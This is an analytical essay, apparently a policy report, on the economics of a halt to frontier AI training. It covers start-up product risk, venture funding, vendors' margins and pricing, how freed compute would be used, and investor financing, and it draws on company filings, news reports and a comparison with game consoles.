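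Investors have noticed the risk. In late January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for its office assistant, including one that reviews contracts. Within days, shares in software, financial services and asset management companies lost roughly $285 billion in value, and LegalZoom fell by nearly 20% (Monasterio, 2026, *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*). These losses reflect investors' fears, since the companies' customers had hardly had time to leave.

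AI vendors sometimes close products that other companies had feared competing with. When OpenAI launched Agent Builder in October 2025, it looked like a threat to companies that sell workflow automation, but OpenAI later scheduled it to close in November 2026. A start-up that left the market out of fear would have done so because of a product scheduled to last about 14 months.

The usual advice to founders is to build for the next model. Sam Altman said on a podcast in April 2024 that most start-ups should assume models would keep improving at the same rate, and that OpenAI would "steamroll" those that only patched the current model's weaknesses. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has told developers to build for the model they expect in six months. Both men work for companies that gain when customers plan around the next release, but Harvey's experience suggests the advice was sound.

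### How the risk shortens projects

A long project is exposed to this risk before it has earned anything. Suppose a start-up takes *b* months to build a product, and in every month, including those, there is a chance *h* that something overtakes it. On average the start-up gets

*L* = (1 − *h*)ᵇ / *h*

months of sales. Ignoring discounting, the project is worth starting if it costs less than *L* months of profit.

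Suppose that *h* is 4%, of which 3 points come from vendors' new models and 1 point from ordinary competitors. A permanent halt would remove the 3 points. But competitors may find a product easier to copy if the underlying model never changes, so the last column of the table doubles their contribution to 2 points.

| Time to build | Months of sales without a halt (*h* = 4%) | Under a permanent halt (*h* = 1%) | Under a permanent halt with easier copying (*h* = 2%) |
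|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 | 97 | 47 |
| 12 months | 15 | 89 | 39 |
| 24 months | 9 | 79 | 31 |

Without a halt, a two-year project has to earn back its cost in nine months of sales on average, so founders have good reason to choose small products they can launch quickly. A halt helps long projects most. Even with easier copying, the expected sales period more than triples for the two-year project, while roughly doubling for the three-month one.

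A temporary halt helps less and can do harm. Suppose a start-up begins a 12-month project on the first day of a two-year halt, and *h* stays at 1% until the halt ends. If *h* then returned to its usual 4%, the start-up could expect about 30 months of sales. If years of postponed improvements instead arrived at once and overtook every surviving product, it could expect about 10 months, compared with 15 if there had been no halt.

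### Engineering around a known model

A company that finds a fault in today's model can work around it or wait for the vendor to fix it. Suppose a model misreads one in 30 handwritten dental charts. The company could write a program that compares each chart with the patient's earlier records and sends doubtful ones to a person. If the next model reads the charts properly, that work is wasted. Under a halt, the program would stay useful because the fault would remain.

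Companies would also learn more about a model the longer they used it. Verint, the customer-service company that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, could measure its automatic checkers' mistakes only after people had graded a sample of answers. A company that kept the same model for five years could collect thousands of graded answers and learn which kinds a person needs to check. People trying to trick the model would also learn more about it, so some of the company's work would go into defending against them.

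A halt would most help tools for a single trade, because they have few customers to share the cost. Suppose software for boat surveyors costs $1.5 million and takes a year to build, and 300 customers each bring in $100 a month in profit. It needs 50 months of sales to break even. In the table, a one-year project gets 15 months without a halt, 39 under a halt with easier copying and 89 under a halt without easier copying. The software would therefore break even only if there were a halt and few competitors copied it, though a market that small may not attract many.

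Paul Monasterio, who runs the insurance AI company Kalepa, thinks the advantages that last are trust, network effects, physical assets and data that general models lack. He would gain if investors agreed with him. But these advantages take years to build, and a halt would give small companies more time to do so.

None of this helps if today's models are too weak for the products people want, but there are signs that they are good enough for many. *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) reports that customers' spending on Anthropic's flagship model was levelling off in August 2026 because cheaper models had proved capable. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* describes a similar change. A product that already runs well on a cheaper model would lose little if the best models stopped improving. However, total spending is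 a poor guide to what the most ambitious start-ups need, since they may account for only a small part of it.

### Products that need a better model

Some products exist only because their makers expected a better model or got one. In early 2024 StackBlitz, which makes browser-based programming tools, tried to build a product that would turn a written description into a working web application. It shelved the project because the models were not good enough, according to its chief executive, Eric Simons. The company resumed work after seeing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, launched the product as Bolt in October, and reported annualised revenue of $4 million about a month later. If a halt on training had begun that spring, the project would probably have stayed shelved.

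Nobody has counted how many start-ups are in this position. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow development worried some of their start-up customers. Worrying is much less drastic than cancelling a product, and the pledges fell well short of a halt. Still, a company that saw the next model only as a threat would have welcomed a delay.

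Other start-ups lose money on every customer and expect cheaper models to make them profitable. A halt would hurt them less than it would have hurt Bolt, because engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Monasterio points out that lower costs also make it easier for a vendor to offer the same product.

### Vendors that can no longer train

A vendor that can't sell a better model has to grow in some other way, and entering its customers' markets is an obvious option. Monasterio expects Anthropic to do this even without a halt, because it has committed to spending so much on computing that it has to grow quickly. A halt would also leave the vendor with engineers who have no models to train. The AI Futures Project's strictest rule, which reserves all compute for outside customers, would probably not stop those engineers from building applications, since the users of an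 application like Claude Code are also outside customers.

This could cancel the benefit of a halt for product companies. Suppose half of the 3-point risk from vendors in the example comes from new models and half from vendors' own products. If a halt removed the risk from new models but doubled the risk from vendors' products, the total would still be 4% a month, and any increase in copying would raise it.

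Vendors can also decide who gets their best models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it quietly reduced the model's performance for customers building their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, it agreed to tell them when they were getting a weaker model. The Decoder reports that the official purpose was to stop foreign adversaries and rival laboratories from using Anthropic's models to improve their technology, but that developers suspected Anthropic of protecting its own products. Two months earlier, Martin Casado, an investor on Cursor's board, had predicted that only the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them.

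A halt could make such a gap last. Today a product company that can't get a vendor's best model can hope for an equally good one from a competitor within months. If a halt began while a vendor held a stronger, unreleased model, the vendor could use it in its own products for as long as the halt lasted, unless the rules forbade this. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a related worry among critics of the slowdown, that it would strengthen the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. How far this applies to a halt depends on whether companies behind the frontier could still train models as good as the existing ones. Cursor, for example, has trained its own programming models so that it depends less on its suppliers.

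Governments could limit the damage with a separate rule. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes to bar vendors from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service that slows competitors and favours their own applications. That rule would be worth having without a halt, but it would matter more under one, because product companies could not switch to a better model.

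Adoption may rise even when product companies do badly. If Anthropic offers a better contract-review tool for less money, law firms switch and benefit, as Monasterio says. A forecaster who counted start-ups would record a decline even in a year when more lawyers were using AI. The exception is trades too small to interest a large vendor. If the vendor's general assistant is not good enough for boat surveyors, and the start-ups that might have served them have closed, the surveyors have no suitable AI tool.

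### When each side's investment depends on the other's

*General purpose technologies: 'Engines of growth'?*, a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, sets out a theory of how the makers of a core technology and the makers of its applications affect each other. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, the electric motor or the semiconductor, spreads through many industries, keeps improving, and becomes valuable largely through further inventions in the industries that use it. Faster chips, for example, give a hearing-aid company more reason to invest in better hearing aids. As hearing aids and other products improve, the chip maker can sell more chips, so it has more reason to improve them.

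Each side spends less on research than would be best for both, because it pays for its own research while the other side gets part of the gain. The industries that use the technology also affect each other. When a company spends money on hearing aids, it gives the chip maker a reason to produce a chip that also benefits, say, camera makers, but the company ignores that benefit when it sets its budget.

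A halt would break part of this cycle. Sales of dental software could no longer help to pay for a model that makes hospital software better, and product companies would have no improvements to prepare for. A small example with invented numbers shows how this could discourage them. Let *z* be the quality of a vendor's model and *T* the quality of a product built on it. The product company chooses *T* to maximise

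(1 + *βz*)*T* − *T*²/2,

where the first term is its revenue, the second is its development cost, and *β* measures how much a better model adds to the return on improving the product. Its best choice is *T* = 1 + *βz*. The vendor faces the same kind of problem, and its best choice is *z* = 1 + 0.5*T*.

If *β* is 0.5, both qualities eventually settle at 2. If a halt held *z* at 1, the product company's quality would stop at 1.5, a quarter lower, even though the halt didn't restrict that company.

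Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that *β* is positive. That fits Bolt, which a better model turned into a business, but not Harvey's original system, which better models replaced. If *β* is −0.5, the product's quality settles at 0.4 without a halt and at 0.5 with *z* held at 1. So the theory doesn't determine whether a halt discourages product companies in general. The effect depends on whether a better model makes their work more valuable or unnecessary, and many companies do some work of each kind. A company that collects patient records with permission and writes corrections for a model's arithmetic would probably find that the next model made the records more valuable and the corrections unnecessary.

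The 1995 paper also offers some support for the stability claim. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found that each side innovates more slowly when it has trouble forecasting the other's progress. Under a long halt, product companies would know almost exactly how good the models would be in three years. Vendors could still improve the core technology's price, speed and tools.

### What game consoles suggest

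Video-game consoles are a good test because their makers usually keep the basic hardware the same for five to seven years, and outside companies write many of the games. The games still improve during that time. The studio Naughty Dog released the first *Uncharted* game for Sony's PlayStation 3 in 2007 and *The Last of Us* for the same console in 2013. The later game looked far better because the studio had learned how to use the console's processor, which was notoriously difficult to program.

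New games also keep old consoles attractive to buyers. Matthew Clements and Hiroshi Ohashi studied the US market from 1994 to 2002 and found that low prices did most to attract buyers early in a console's life, while a wider choice of games mattered more later. Developers evidently thought it worth making games for consoles that had been on sale for years.

But unfamiliar products get harder to sell as a platform ages. Joost Rietveld and J. P. Eggers studied British video game sales from 2000 to 2007 and found that people who bought a console late tended to buy fewer games and to prefer well-known ones. Games released late in a console's life therefore sold less well on average, even though more people owned the machine, and the drop was largest for the most original games. If AI buyers behave the same way, a start-up with a new kind of product should launch it early in a halt, because cautious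 firms that adopt later may choose whatever their competitors already use.

Consoles also show the danger of easy copying. By 1982 dozens of companies were making games for the Atari 2600, released in 1977, and Atari had little power to keep poor ones out. US sales of home video games fell from around $3 billion in 1983 to around $100 million in 1985. The console's age was only one cause of the crash; cheap home computers and overproduction also contributed. Nintendo later used a lockout chip to control who could publish for its console, and limited most publishers to five games a year. An AI vendor could also restrict which products run on its model, but it would then be deciding which companies could compete with it.

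The comparison with game consoles is weaker on the two points that matter most. A new AI model can sometimes do a product's whole job, but a new PlayStation can't write its own games, so game studios have never faced the risk of being replaced by the next platform, which a halt would remove for AI developers. Studios also know that the console maker is working on a successor. Consoles are therefore reasonable evidence that developers will invest in a fixed platform for several years, but poor evidence of what they would do if nobody were allowed to build the next one.

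### What venture funding depends on

Most young product companies spend more than they earn and depend on venture capital, which investors provide in exchange for shares in risky new companies. Venture capital is plentiful at the moment. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion of venture investment worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). AI companies received almost two thirds of that quarter's venture funding, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

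Product companies get only a small part of this funding. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, separates "vertical applications", which apply AI to particular industries, from "horizontal platforms", which include the companies that train models. These categories don't exactly separate product companies from model trainers, since a general writing assistant counts as horizontal whoever trained its model. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals* gives the split for that quarter.

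| First quarter of 2026 | Investment | Deals | Average deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal platforms | $197 billion | 396 | $497 million |
| Vertical applications | $22 billion | 948 | $23 million |

Vertical applications received less than 9% of the quarter's $255.5 billion of AI investment. The number of deals was also about 18% below the 2025 quarterly average, calculated from the 4,609 deals for that year in PitchBook's *AI market map*. Deals declined while models were improving quickly, so fast progress does not guarantee funding for the companies that build on it. Investors across the whole venture market are making fewer and larger investments. The number of deals worldwide fell by 23% over the first three quarters of 2026 (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*).

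PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* attributes its optimism about young companies to AI, "its rapid development cycles" and growing demand from large corporations. A halt would end much of the rapid development but could leave the demand in place. The outlook's optimism also depends on investors being able to get their money out by selling their companies or listing them on a stock exchange. This was still difficult in mid-2026. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by PitchBook and the US venture capital association, warned after SpaceX's huge listing that "a few good exits do not make a great liquidity market".

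If investors lost interest, many start-ups would probably raise no money, rather than raise it on worse terms. PitchBook's Zheng told Fortune (2026) that companies unable to raise money on strong terms were generally not raising any. Shares in start-ups that last raised money in 2021 or 2022 were selling at median discounts of 54% and 59%, compared with 5% or less for start-ups that had raised money in the past two years. High prices during the 2021 boom explain part of that difference, but the difference still suggests that start-ups can lose investors' interest quickly. A start-up that needs a new funding round every 18 months or so would then have little time to benefit from a longer product life.

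Venture capital also suits some of the products a halt would favour poorly. A venture fund expects most of its investments to fail and needs a few to become enormous. The boat surveyors' software would make $360,000 in profit a year however long it lasted, which could be a good living for a small team but would hardly matter to a fund. A halt could therefore make more products worth building, even though fewer of them would attract venture investors. Money for the others would have to come from founders' savings, bank loans, customers who pay in advance, or established software companies that already serve the trade. Programming agents would help by reducing how much money a small team needs.

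## How vendors' prices, subsidies and customer support would change

The funding claim depends on vendors charging customers less than it costs to serve them, and on investors covering the difference because they expect better models later. If this is happening, a halt would raise the price of existing models for everyone who builds on them. Outsiders could do little to test this until Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, appeared on 26 October. Together with OpenAI's accounts for 2025, it suggests that losses have come mostly from training, and that paying customers on average already cover the cost of running the models they use.

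### Why a vendor would sell below cost

A vendor can afford to lose money on new customers if they will spend much more later. *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research company Sacra, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Some of that growth came from customers giving existing models more work, which could continue under a halt. The rest came from new models that could do work the old ones couldn't, and if no such models are coming, a vendor has no reason to subsidize customers in the hope of that growth.

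Vendors are less likely to recover what they spend on subsidizing consumers. PitchBook (2026) estimates that 41% of OpenAI's subscribers leave within a year. If that rate stayed constant, the average subscriber would stay for about 1.4 years beyond the first. OpenAI would then have to earn about $70 a year from each remaining subscriber to make up for losing $100 on each new one.

Vendors also subsidize access to collect usage data. Conversations show where a model fails, and the vendor can train the next model on them. Vendors generally promise not to train on business customers' data without permission, so this is mainly a reason to offer consumers cheap or free access.

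Vendors also cut prices to take customers from each other. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work for hundreds of engineers at Rippling, an HR software company, while OpenAI's did 16%. OpenAI undercut Anthropic, and the positions have since reversed, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, adds that OpenAI gave discounts to the programming company Replit, the training company DataCamp and a US bank. But a discounted price can still be above cost, so large discounts don't prove large subsidies.

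### What training and serving cost

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* made its audited accounts for 2025 public. The Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The table compares these accounts, including figures reported by TechSpot, with Anthropic's first half of 2026. Anthropic's research costs and costs of serving customers come from Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), and its operating loss comes from Parekh.

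| Billions of dollars | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 13.1 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Research and development, including training | 9.7 | 19.2 |
| Sales, marketing, administration and other costs | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 20.9 |

The figures for sales, marketing, administration and other costs are each company's total minus the other two costs. Kahn describes all of the $9.7 billion as computing for research, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller figure for all of Anthropic's computing in the same period. The $9.7 billion therefore probably includes researchers' pay. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the compute bill leaves up to $6.5 billion for research computing.

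Without its $19.2 billion in research spending, which accounted for nearly all of its loss, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion. Anthropic's investors have had to cover very little in losses. By the end of June, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion of it, so its operations since 2021, including any discounts, had used less than $10 billion of investors' money.

### Whether paid use covers its own cost

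Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, a gross margin of 85%. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo described this figure as one of the surprises in the company's filing. A few months earlier, PitchBook had estimated the margin at about 44%, so outside estimates of these companies' costs are very uncertain.

The 85% is somewhat flattering. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the whole bill as revenue and lists the cloud company's share under sales and marketing, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. That share is a cost of making the sale, but it doesn't appear in the cost of serving. Computing capacity has also become more expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher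 prices, and the ratio of its revenue to its total spending on computing fell from 2.08 to 1.72, according to Sacra.

OpenAI's margin is lower and less certain. The accounts imply about 43%, while The Decoder reports an adjusted figure of 33%, down from 40% in 2024 and well below the company's 46% target. The adjusted figure probably includes some costs of running models that the accounts list elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that running the models cost OpenAI $4 billion in a period when it earned $6 billion, a margin of around 30%.

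These figures cover both paying and non-paying users. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion a year running models for 910 million non-paying users, or $3.20 per user, and that the 33% margin includes this cost. Excluding it would raise the margin on paid use to roughly 55%. OpenAI tracks a similar measure internally, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Fortune (2025) reported that this share had improved during 2025.

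So on average, paid use covers its running cost at both companies. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, written before the prospectus appeared, described AI use as still partly subsidised and predicted that investors would soon end the subsidy. Particular plans and customers may still be subsidised, but the average business customer who pays by use helps pay for Anthropic's research.

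### How far prices would have to move

The same accounts can be used to estimate roughly how far each vendor could cut its prices, or would have to raise them, to break even during a halt. The estimates in the table assume that research and development stops completely and that customers buy exactly as much as before.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor stops paying for research computing | 55% cut | 13% rise |
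| The vendor still pays for research computing but leaves it idle | 15% cut | 94% rise |

The second row for OpenAI assumes that the $10.6 billion of research spending it paid to Microsoft in 2025 was all for computing. OpenAI has grown quickly since then, with revenue of $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, but its training costs have grown too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training this year, so chips left idle by a halt would be a heavier burden now than in 2025.

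Vendors could not quickly escape that burden. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and could not cancel 70% of them. By November, total commitments reached $895 billion, much of it due after 2030. The vendor owes the money whether or not it uses the chips, so an abrupt halt would leave it much closer to the second row than the first.

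OpenAI could also eliminate a small loss without raising prices. Without research spending, it would still have lost $1.7 billion in 2025, and cutting its spending on free use by three fifths would have covered that loss. A vendor in that position would probably reduce free access first, because business customers can take their revenue to a competitor.

### Free use, data and the promise of a lead

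Under a strict halt, vendors would lose two reasons to offer free access. They could no longer hope to sell today's free users a much better model, and they could not train on those users' conversations if the rules forbade it, as the AI Futures Project proposes. The conversations would keep some of their value if a looser halt let vendors keep repairing existing models, or if the halt was short and vendors could save the conversations for later.

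OpenAI would still have a reason to keep free access under a halt, because it could still earn money from advertising. Its advertising business was bringing in about $1 billion a year by August 2026, according to Sacra. That is about a third of PitchBook's estimate for the cost of free use, although the estimate is older and free use has probably grown. Users might see more advertisements and tighter limits. Adoption would suffer less than one would expect from the number of users, since most businesses that rely on a model every day can afford $20 a month. People who have not yet tried a model would be most affected.

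Vendors have also spent heavily in the hope of a lasting lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of Anthropic's plan as using AI to speed up its own development, and notes the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. That plan would be useless during a halt. But the plan justifies spending on research, which the halt would stop, so customers would lose only the part of the money that had been paying for their discounts or for help with adoption.

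### Help with adoption

Customers often need help putting a model to use as well as a low price. A vendor may send engineers to work inside a client company for months, connecting the model to its systems and rewriting its procedures. The vendor may also pay for the training of consultants, who then do this work for their own clients, or give start-ups credits to spend on its models. Vendors rarely publish what they spend on these engineers and credits.

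In 2026, Anthropic initially committed $100 million to its Claude Partner Network for training, technical support and joint marketing, or about 0.3% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Sacra also describes a $200 million partnership with Snowflake, a data company, but that figure doesn't measure support spending because it covers access to the models as well as joint selling. The rest of Anthropic's sales and marketing budget doesn't measure it either, because it includes the cloud companies' share of sales.

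Clients pay consulting firms to do much of the work of adopting AI models. PwC builds Claude into the projects it sells, and one of these reportedly cut an underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Clients that pay for such projects because current models save them money would keep paying during a halt. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 of its employees, though they may or may not be using it.

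A simple calculation suggests that vendors would also keep helping their larger customers. Suppose an engineer who costs $500,000 a year spends three months helping a client that would otherwise not have started. That help costs the vendor $125,000. About 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and the average, excluding the five largest, was roughly $1.5 million. At a margin of 85%, an average customer would cover the cost of the engineer's time in about five weeks, while one that spent only $100,000 a year would take nearly 18 months. Revenue from existing models would therefore be enough to justify helping the average customer. The vendor might well stop helping the smaller one, particularly if it thought the halt would soon end and the customer would then choose again.

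Credits would become cheaper for vendors to offer if the halt left them with spare chips, and harder to justify if it shut down many chips. If serving a customer costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, a vendor can honour a $100,000 credit for about $15,000. When chips are scarce, the vendor also gives up the chance to sell that capacity to a paying customer.

Engineers who had worked on training could help with customer support, though not all would be good at it or willing. Someone who designs training runs may have no interest in working on an insurer's claims database.

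### Moving chips from training to customers

Computing power no longer used for training would push prices down more than anything else. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of the company's compute bill went on serving customers. The share is about 27% if nearly all of the $2.4 billion cost of serving was computing. If serving customers also uses 27% of the chips, and a halt moved all the other chips to that work, capacity for customers would grow by a factor of 3.7.

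How far prices would fall depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If capacity grows by a factor of *K*, and the vendor lowers its price until customers use all of it, the new price as a share of the old one is

*K*^(−1/*ε*).

The table applies this to four things that could happen to the chips. It assumes that current customers already use all the capacity set aside for them and that other vendors' prices move in the same way.

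| What happens to the chips | Capacity for customers (today = 1) | Price if *ε* = 1 | Price if *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them serve customers | 3.7 | 27% of today's | 52% |
| 70% serve customers | 2.6 | 39% | 62% |
| Those used for research stand idle | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of all chips shut down and the rest serve customers | 0.74 | 135% | 116% |

If a halt leaves the research chips idle, the vendor gains no capacity to run existing models and still has to pay for the chips. A halt that shuts down most chips, as might happen under a hurried international agreement, makes existing models more expensive even if vendors use every remaining chip to run them.

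Elasticity also affects how willingly a vendor would cut its prices. If *ε* is 2, cutting prices enough to fill the chips nearly doubles revenue, so the vendor gains. If *ε* is 1, revenue stays the same however far the price falls, and the vendor would cut prices only to match its competitors. There is no reliable estimate of *ε*. Anthropic calculated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but total revenue still grew by 47%, and nobody can tell how much of the extra use came from the lower prices.

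There is reasonable evidence that vendors have been short of computing capacity. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has had to buy expensive computing at short notice. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, claimed that customers would have adopted its products faster if more computing had been available. Friar had an interest in persuading investors that computing pays for itself, and her comparison of revenue with computing power shows only that both roughly tripled each year. Still, a company that pays extra for chips at short notice probably has customers waiting for the capacity.

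Customers might fill the freed capacity in about ten months if prices stayed the same and use grew by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue did in the summer. Further growth would require new chips. Anthropic has many on order, with $69.8 billion due in the year from October 2026, compared with the roughly $39 billion a year it now spends on computing. The price cut would therefore come early in the halt, and later prices would depend on whether vendors and their suppliers kept building.

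The rules could create a new subsidy. Under the 70/25 regime, a vendor could use one unit of computing to make models more capable for every 14 units it used to serve customers. A vendor with too little customer demand to fill its 70% might sell below cost to keep its research going.

### The price falls a halt would prevent

Prices would also fall without a halt. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. For example, models as good as GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens (the word fragments by which vendors charge) in 2021 and six cents in 2024. At that pace, prices would reach the levels in the table's first row within three to seven months.

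A large part of this decline comes from training new models that are much smaller than older ones but perform as well. A halt could allow these models, since they are no more capable than existing ones, but a rule reserving every chip for serving customers would leave none for training them. Engineers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

If engineering alone cut prices threefold a year, models of today's quality would cost less under the halt than without it for the first six to 13 months, depending on *ε*, and more after that. These dates depend on the tenfold estimate, which describes the past and may not hold. Still, they suggest that a forecaster who accounts for the freed chips should also account for the cheaper models that customers would not get.

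A firm usually has to migrate to a new model to benefit from the ordinary decline in prices, while chips freed by a halt on training would lower the price of the model it already uses. A hospital that avoids migrations because each one needs approval could gain more from the halt's price cut, even though that cut would be smaller.

The effect on adoption depends on the size of the model bill. Suppose the insurer's claims system saves it $50,000 a month after paying $5,000 for the model. Doubling the price would lengthen the time to recover its $600,000 integration cost from 12 months to a little over 13. If a software company's programming agents save it $50,000 a month after paying $50,000 for the model, doubling the price would eliminate the saving. Many large users of agents were already complaining about costs in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes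 Altman calling this "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

### Competition when nobody can train a better model

Nicolas thinks that competition pushes the price of a model towards the cost of running it, and that vendors can charge more only by staying ahead with newer models. If he is right, a halt would remove that option, and vendors with similar models would have to compete on price, reliability and help with integration. The 85% margin leaves plenty of room for price cuts. Vendors were already moving this way in October 2026, when Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic as both prepared to sell shares.

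Long contracts for computing would intensify the competition. A vendor that has to pay for its chips whether or not they are used gains from selling their use at any price that covers its other costs, mainly staff and the cloud companies' commission. Some vendors might then fail, leaving the survivors free to raise prices. Anthropic seems safe from failure for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what its computing contracts required over the following year.

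Prices would fall less for a model with no close rival. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $2 for Sonnet 5.5. If a halt kept rivals from matching Fable, its price could stay high while Sonnet and its many competitors got cheaper. Adopters who need only a moderately capable model would benefit most.

Prices might also rise again later in a long halt. In economists' standard models of switching costs, sellers charge little to attract customers, then charge more once leaving would be expensive. A vendor that expected market shares to settle after the first year would therefore have good reason to offer low prices early. Software companies can probably resist a later rise, since Rippling shifted a large share of its coding work from one vendor to another in a few months. But a bank that needs months of validation before it can change models would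 be wise to have later prices written into its contract.

Such a firm may value reliability more than a low price. A vendor with spare chips could guarantee capacity at busy hours and relax the limits that frustrate its heaviest users. If the halt took those chips out of use, such guarantees would become scarce and expensive.

### Subscriptions, pay-per-use and open weights

Flat-rate subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Subsidies to paying customers are most likely on these plans, because a heavy user pays the same as a light one. At a serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of use, Anthropic would lose money on a $200 monthly plan only if the subscriber used more than about $1,330 worth at pay-per-use prices. Programming agents that run all day can exceed that. According to Parekh, Anthropic stopped people from running other companies' agents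 heavily on its flat-rate plans in April 2026.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tested the plans' limits and found that $200 bought about five times as much use from Anthropic as from OpenAI, measured at pay-per-use prices. Parekh reports that both companies were already trimming their subsidies before selling shares, though no halt was in prospect. A halt would probably change usage limits more than subscription prices. Vendors could raise the limits if they had spare chips and would lower them if chips were short. The advertised price would stay at $20 or $200 in both cases, so forecasters who tracked only that price would miss the change.

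Pay-per-use access, the other 79%, already earns much more than it costs to supply, so its price could fall considerably as the halt freed chips from training. Large customers rarely pay the list price. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers lower rates to those that commit to a minimum spend over several years, but managers at three software companies said the discount ends once a customer reaches the limit in its contract. During a halt, buyers would be more willing to sign such contracts because they would not be stuck with an outdated model, and vendors with enormous computing bills would be eager for guaranteed income. But a firm that signed in the first month might overpay unless its contract passed on later price cuts.

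Companies that host open-weight models did not pay to train them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, is available from American hosts such as Fireworks, which offers to run it only in the United States and keep no customer data. Because any host can offer the same model, competition keeps its price near the cost of chips and staff, and a loss of faith in future models would not by itself raise that price. Hosts have few training chips of their own to switch to running models, so their prices would fall only if the companies that train models, or their cloud suppliers, rented out chips they no longer needed.

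Open-weight models also limit what Anthropic or OpenAI can charge for models of similar quality. A halt that stopped new open-weight releases would keep this limit in place for today's middling models but would never extend it to the best ones. If the halt shut down most of the world's AI chips, companies that host open-weight models would have to raise their prices, like other vendors. A firm running an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid the increase if the halt let it keep using them.

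## Whether investors would keep funding AI under a halt

On average, paying customers cover the cost of running the models they use. But many of the chips that run those models belong to companies that haven't yet earned back the purchase price. Shareholders and lenders supplied much of the money for the chips because they expected better models and growing demand for computing. A halt would end part of that expectation, so some of that funding would stop.

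### Where the money comes from

Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) cites estimates that their capital spending will reach around $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027. All but Oracle can pay for much of this with profits from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping.

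High share prices help, because a company can then raise money or pay its staff by issuing fewer shares. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI. A simple formula shows how much a price can depend on expected growth. If a company pays its owners *D* next year, the payment grows at a rate *g* for ever, and investors require a return of *r*, the company is worth

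*D* / (*r* − *g*).

With *r* at 9% and *g* at 6%, the company is worth about 33 times next year's payment. If investors lower *g* to 5%, its value falls by a quarter, to 25 times the payment. Raising *r* to 10% has the same effect, so nobody can tell from a share price alone whether investors expect slower progress or higher interest rates.

OpenAI has no listed shares and depends on private investors, who need to believe that someone will later pay more for their stakes. One of them is SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that itself borrows heavily.

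Lenders matter most to the "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. *中金：AI“次贷”的金融裂缝* (2026), by the Chinese investment bank CICC, found that four listed neoclouds had net debts of about 7.5 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 0.1 times for six large technology companies.

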